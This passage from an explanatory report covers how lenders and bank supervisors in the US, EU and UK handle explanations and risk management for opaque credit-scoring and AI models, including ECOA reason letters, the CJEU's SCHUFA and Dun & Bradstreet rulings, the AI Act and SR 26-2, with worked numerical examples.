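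A vendor can also replace a model, so last year's tests no longer apply to the one in use. Young, for example, got a puzzling result for DeepSeek-R1. The model's weights are public, but he used it through an online service and could not rule out that the service had changed it. A bank that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers avoids unannounced changes and can inspect the network, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

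Even with a closed model, a bank can test how easily the advice changes. Suppose staff write 200 invented briefings and run each one twice as written and once with an added sentence saying that the governor favours a cut. Between the two identical runs, 5 recommendations change to a cut, compared with 30 when the sentence is added. The governor's opinion therefore accounts for about 25 of the changes, whatever reasons the model gives for them. Staff can repeat the test whenever the vendor announces an update, and every few weeks in case the vendor updates the model without announcing it.

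## What must a bank be able to explain to customers and supervisors?

A rejected loan applicant cannot test the lender's model with invented applications to find out why she was refused, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her. Bank supervisors can demand much more, but they have set few exact standards for explaining a model.

The applicant in the earlier example has a monthly income of 2,400 and credit-card debt of 6,000. The lender's model rejected her, but would have accepted her if her debt had been 4,500 or her income 2,900. In the first version of this example, she lives in the United States and the amounts are in dollars.

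### Specific reasons under American law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and does not let the lender simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or passing score. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the score and the main factors that lowered it.

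According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons for refusing her a loan is unlikely to help her. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, even if she cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Her letter could therefore list "credit-card debt" and "income" without mentioning that she would have been approved with $1,500 less debt.

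Regulators wrote these rules with scorecards in mind, in which each factor earns points. Suppose an applicant scores 145 and the passing score is 185. The commentary offers two ways to pick the principal reasons for rejecting her. The lender can look for the factors on which she scored furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
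|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card debt | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| Payment record | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 145 | 190 | 220 |

She lost the most points on debt (25) and credit history (15) when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, but on income (35) and debt (30) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons would therefore send her a different letter depending on the method, and the commentary allows either.

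A black-box model doesn't assign points to each factor as a scorecard does, so the lender needs another way to measure each factor's effect, such as Shapley values. These values depend on which group the lender compares a rejected applicant with. Comparing her with people who were only just approved seems especially useful to her, since they got the loan, but even that comparison doesn't reliably tell her what to change.

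In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act against many lenders, published a circular on complex algorithms. The bureau wrote that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's opacity is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models.

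The bureau issued a second circular in September 2023. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal, and some lenders ticked the nearest box. The bureau warned that this is not enough when the real reason is more specific or is missing from the list. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she uses, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason to give.

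These circulars gave the bureau's reading of the law and were not binding. Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and promised to issue fewer, so lenders can no longer assume that it will act on the view it took in 2022. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons. The changes the bureau proposed to the regulation in November 2025 concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not the statement of reasons. An applicant can also sue without the bureau's help, for her losses and up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages.

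### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

Now suppose that she lives in Germany and her bank refuses her because of a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated a probability and that somebody at the bank made the decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

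On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved an applicant known as OQ, who had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

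A loan officer's signature therefore does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. The Court did not say how often the officer would have to depart from the score. If officers overrule only 2 low scores in 100, the score clearly determines the outcome, but a bank has a good argument that it does not if they overrule 40.

Article 22 still allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that the SCHUFA judgment left largely unexplained.

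### What explanation the Court requires

The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. The operator had refused a customer in Austria after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

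Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because she could not understand either one. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the German example, the bureau could write that her score would have been high enough with 1,500 euros less debt.

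The words "actually applied" matter for black boxes because they appear to require a faithful explanation. Counterfactuals have an advantage here because the bureau can check them by rerunning the model.

However, a true counterfactual can leave out something important. Suppose the model also uses postcodes, and she would have passed if she had lived two streets away. A letter that mentions only her debt is accurate and gives her something she can act on, but it omits the fact she would most want to challenge. The Court's requirement to explain the principles applied should cover the postcode, though a regulator may have to insist on it.

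Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding information. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's in each case. A national law that generally lets trade secrets override the right of access is incompatible with the GDPR. The two interests may conflict less than companies fear, since one customer's counterfactual gives a competitor very little to copy.

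### The AI Act and a newer credit law

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers have to document these systems, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. Banks that use the systems have to monitor them and assess their effect on fundamental rights. *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, by Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) of the Financial Stability Institute, warns that broad definitions of AI may also cover basic statistical models that lenders have used for many years.

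Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. If a bank bases a decision on a high-risk system, and the applicant thinks the decision harms her fundamental rights, she can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will mostly help people whose cases involved more human judgement than OQ's.

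The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Article 86 is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether a customer could use Article 86 before December 2027.

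The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is less well known but may help the applicant sooner. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. When an assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, she can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give her own view, and request a review. These rights apply even if the automated processing was not the only basis for the decision, so she does not have to prove how strongly the bank relied on a score.

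### From the 2011 guidance to SR 26-2

A lender can give every applicant a correct explanation and still have a bad model. In the United States, three agencies check how banks manage that risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their April 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

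| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused models, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences of models |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks in general, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
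| Checking the design | Evidence that theory and method are sound | The same, or interpretability measures or comparison with other models |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Both documents centre on "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who did not build a model criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. Both also call for banks to compare a model's output with what happened. The main change for black boxes is how validators judge a model's design. A validator of a traditional credit model could check whether there was a sensible economic reason to include each variable. SR 26-2 says that this may be impractical for some models, and that interpretability measures or comparison with another model may work better.

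This is a reasonable concession, but the substitutes test different things. Suppose a bank compares its neural network with a simple scorecard on 10,000 applications, and they agree on 9,400. Their agreement is some evidence against gross errors, although both models could have learned the same false pattern, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. On the other 600, the network might be better than the scorecard or badly wrong. Benchmarking identifies those cases, but the validator still has to work out which model is right.

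The definition of model risk has also become narrower. A model that refuses creditworthy people for a spurious reason may cost the bank little, because the bank can lend to somebody else. The agencies could still object on other grounds if the refusals broke the law.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 guidance was not law either, but it listed many things that banks "should" do, whereas the new guidance mostly describes "sound practice". In American Banker's opinion pages, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes a favourable view, arguing that the old guidance was about the risk of using bad models and the new one also recognises the risk of not using models. *Regulators'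 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is less favourable and emphasises how much the agencies have left to bankers, especially on AI agents.

At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The lender in the American example therefore has less official advice specific to credit scoring than before, but its duty to give reasons is unchanged.

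### Generative AI and the missing consultation

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies when a bank scores an applicant with a random forest, but not when a language model reads her bank statements and recommends a refusal. This is odd from the applicant's point of view, because the language model is harder to explain.

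The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from a consulting firm, still described it as planned on 9 July, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. (They had already held one such consultation, the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which drew 49 comments.)

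The OCC (2026) has filled part of the gap on its own. In November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for judging generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. The framework calls these systems "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substitutes for artificial intelligence. Examiners are to give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

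Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it rates a system's risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements and that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, even if opacity makes an outcome harder to explain. A bank that refuses our applicant on a language model's recommendation still has to state its specific reasons, and the text the model writes about its recommendation may not contain them.

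Supervision also continues outside formal guidance. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI in lending, according to a Reuters report relayed by Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*. By October, the questions had widened to Chinese models and whether banks could control autonomous systems, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. This is useful because SR 26-2 largely leaves out smaller banks.

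How hard supervisors should push banks is also a political question. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) had asked the government to clarify the old guidance and train agency staff to drop "ungrounded concerns" about AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, as reported in Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

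### Should supervisors accept models that nobody can fully explain?

The Financial Stability Institute has made the most careful case for flexibility. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability but often depend on it. A board cannot understand a model's limits, and a validator cannot judge its design, if nobody can say how it works. The rules also require the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models, and because opacity adds to a model's risk, explanation matters most when a model is opaque.

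If supervisors applied such rules strictly, they might bar models that predict defaults better. Banks would then misjudge more risks and refuse more people who would have repaid. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore propose letting supervisors accept a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it is "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. The bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output and keep people in charge. It might also need automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions, and a plan for abandoning it quickly.

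They are more cautious about models that determine a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They suggest limiting complex models to certain kinds of loan, or setting a stricter output floor. The floor prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce its capital requirement below a set percentage of what the standard rules would require. That percentage is 72.5% under Basel III, the international capital standard.

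Suppose a bank's only assets are 100 million pounds of consumer loans, which count as 75 million pounds of risk-weighted assets under the standard rules. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs 6 million pounds of capital. Its black-box model puts the risk-weighted assets at only 40 million pounds.

| Rule | Risk counted | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Black box without a floor | £40.0 million | £3.20 million |
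| Black box with the Basel floor (72.5%) | £54.4 million | £4.35 million |
| Black box with a stricter floor (90%, for illustration) | £67.5 million | £5.40 million |
| Standard rules | £75.0 million | £6.00 million |

The floor works even if nobody understands the model. If the model has badly underestimated the risk, the bank still has most of the capital it would otherwise have held. But the stricter floor also cuts the bank's saving from 1.65 million pounds to 0.6 million, so the bank has less reason to develop a better model.

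The proposal depends on complex models being better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that they always are. Tests comparing readable models with black boxes have had mixed results, so a supervisor would have to ask for the bank's own comparison, which is harder to produce than it sounds.

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it used its old scorecard to accept 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and a new black-box model would accept 500 of the 3,000 it refused. The lender has no repayment records for those 500, so its data cannot show that the model is right about them. Yet supporters of such models claim that lending to people like these is the main social benefit. The lender could test the model by lending to a random 100 of the 500 and waiting to see who repays, but it would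 lose whatever they failed to repay. Few banks are likely to do this unless a supervisor asks.

The safeguards also have limits. Stability tests show that a model gives similar answers in similar conditions, but those answers may be consistently wrong. Circuit breakers stop the model in extreme conditions but would not detect a subtle error in ordinary ones. Human oversight has a poor record when the reviewers cannot tell good output from bad.

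None of these measures gives a refused applicant a reason, and a banking supervisor cannot waive the applicant's rights under credit or data protection law. The institute's argument is therefore stronger for capital models than for decisions about individuals, because with capital models the bank bears much of the loss and a floor can limit the damage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect explanations to meet a higher standard when a bank owes them to its customers.

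### What British firms say they understand

In a survey of 118 financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, three quarters were already using AI. 46% of respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The firms attributed their lack of full understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses. Most firms used some explanation method, most commonly feature importance and SHAP.

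The firms assessed themselves, and the survey did not test what they meant by "complete". A firm might have meant that it had full documentation, not that it could follow a neural network's calculations. The figures also predate most banks' use of AI agents. Even so, a striking number of regulated firms admitted that they only partly understood systems they were running.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for model risk in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, but cover all of those banks' models. Under the principles, banks should identify and rank their models, give a senior manager responsibility for them, develop them carefully, have independent people validate them, and limit the use of those that perform badly. The PRA counts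 a lack of explainability as a source of complexity, so an opaque model should get a higher risk rating and a tougher review.

This does not ban black boxes. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models from outside suppliers, which a bank must treat as unfit for purpose if it does not fully understand them. The 2011 American guidance allowed a bank in that position to rely more on testing how the output responds to the inputs and on comparisons with other models. SR 26-2 recognizes that a supplier may withhold its code or data, but still calls for the bank to understand the model's design and performance. Under the Emirati rule, many of the British firms with only a partial understanding would have to stop using those models or get more information from their suppliers.

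### Customers, validators and supervisors

An explanation that helps one reader may be useless to another. In the FCA's experiment, giving customers more detail made them worse at spotting faults in an algorithm's reasoning.

| | Customer | Validator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Why did you refuse me, and what would change the result? | Where does this model go wrong? | Can this bank find and correct its models' errors? |
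| Scope | One decision | The whole model | Many models, at several banks |
| What helps | The true main reasons, the data used and a feasible change | The model, its training data, a simpler rival and results under stress | Validation reports, records of objections and overrides, and outcomes for different groups |
| What helps little | The model's formula | A sample of customer letters | A chart of Shapley values for one applicant |

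Suppose the lender's software records a missing income figure as zero. Our applicant earns 2,400 a month, so if her letter gives the income the model used, she can see that it is wrong. The bank's validator doesn't know her, but can find 900 other applicants who have jobs but a recorded income of zero. If the software came from an outside supplier, a supervisor might find the same error at six other banks, none of which can tell that the others have it too.
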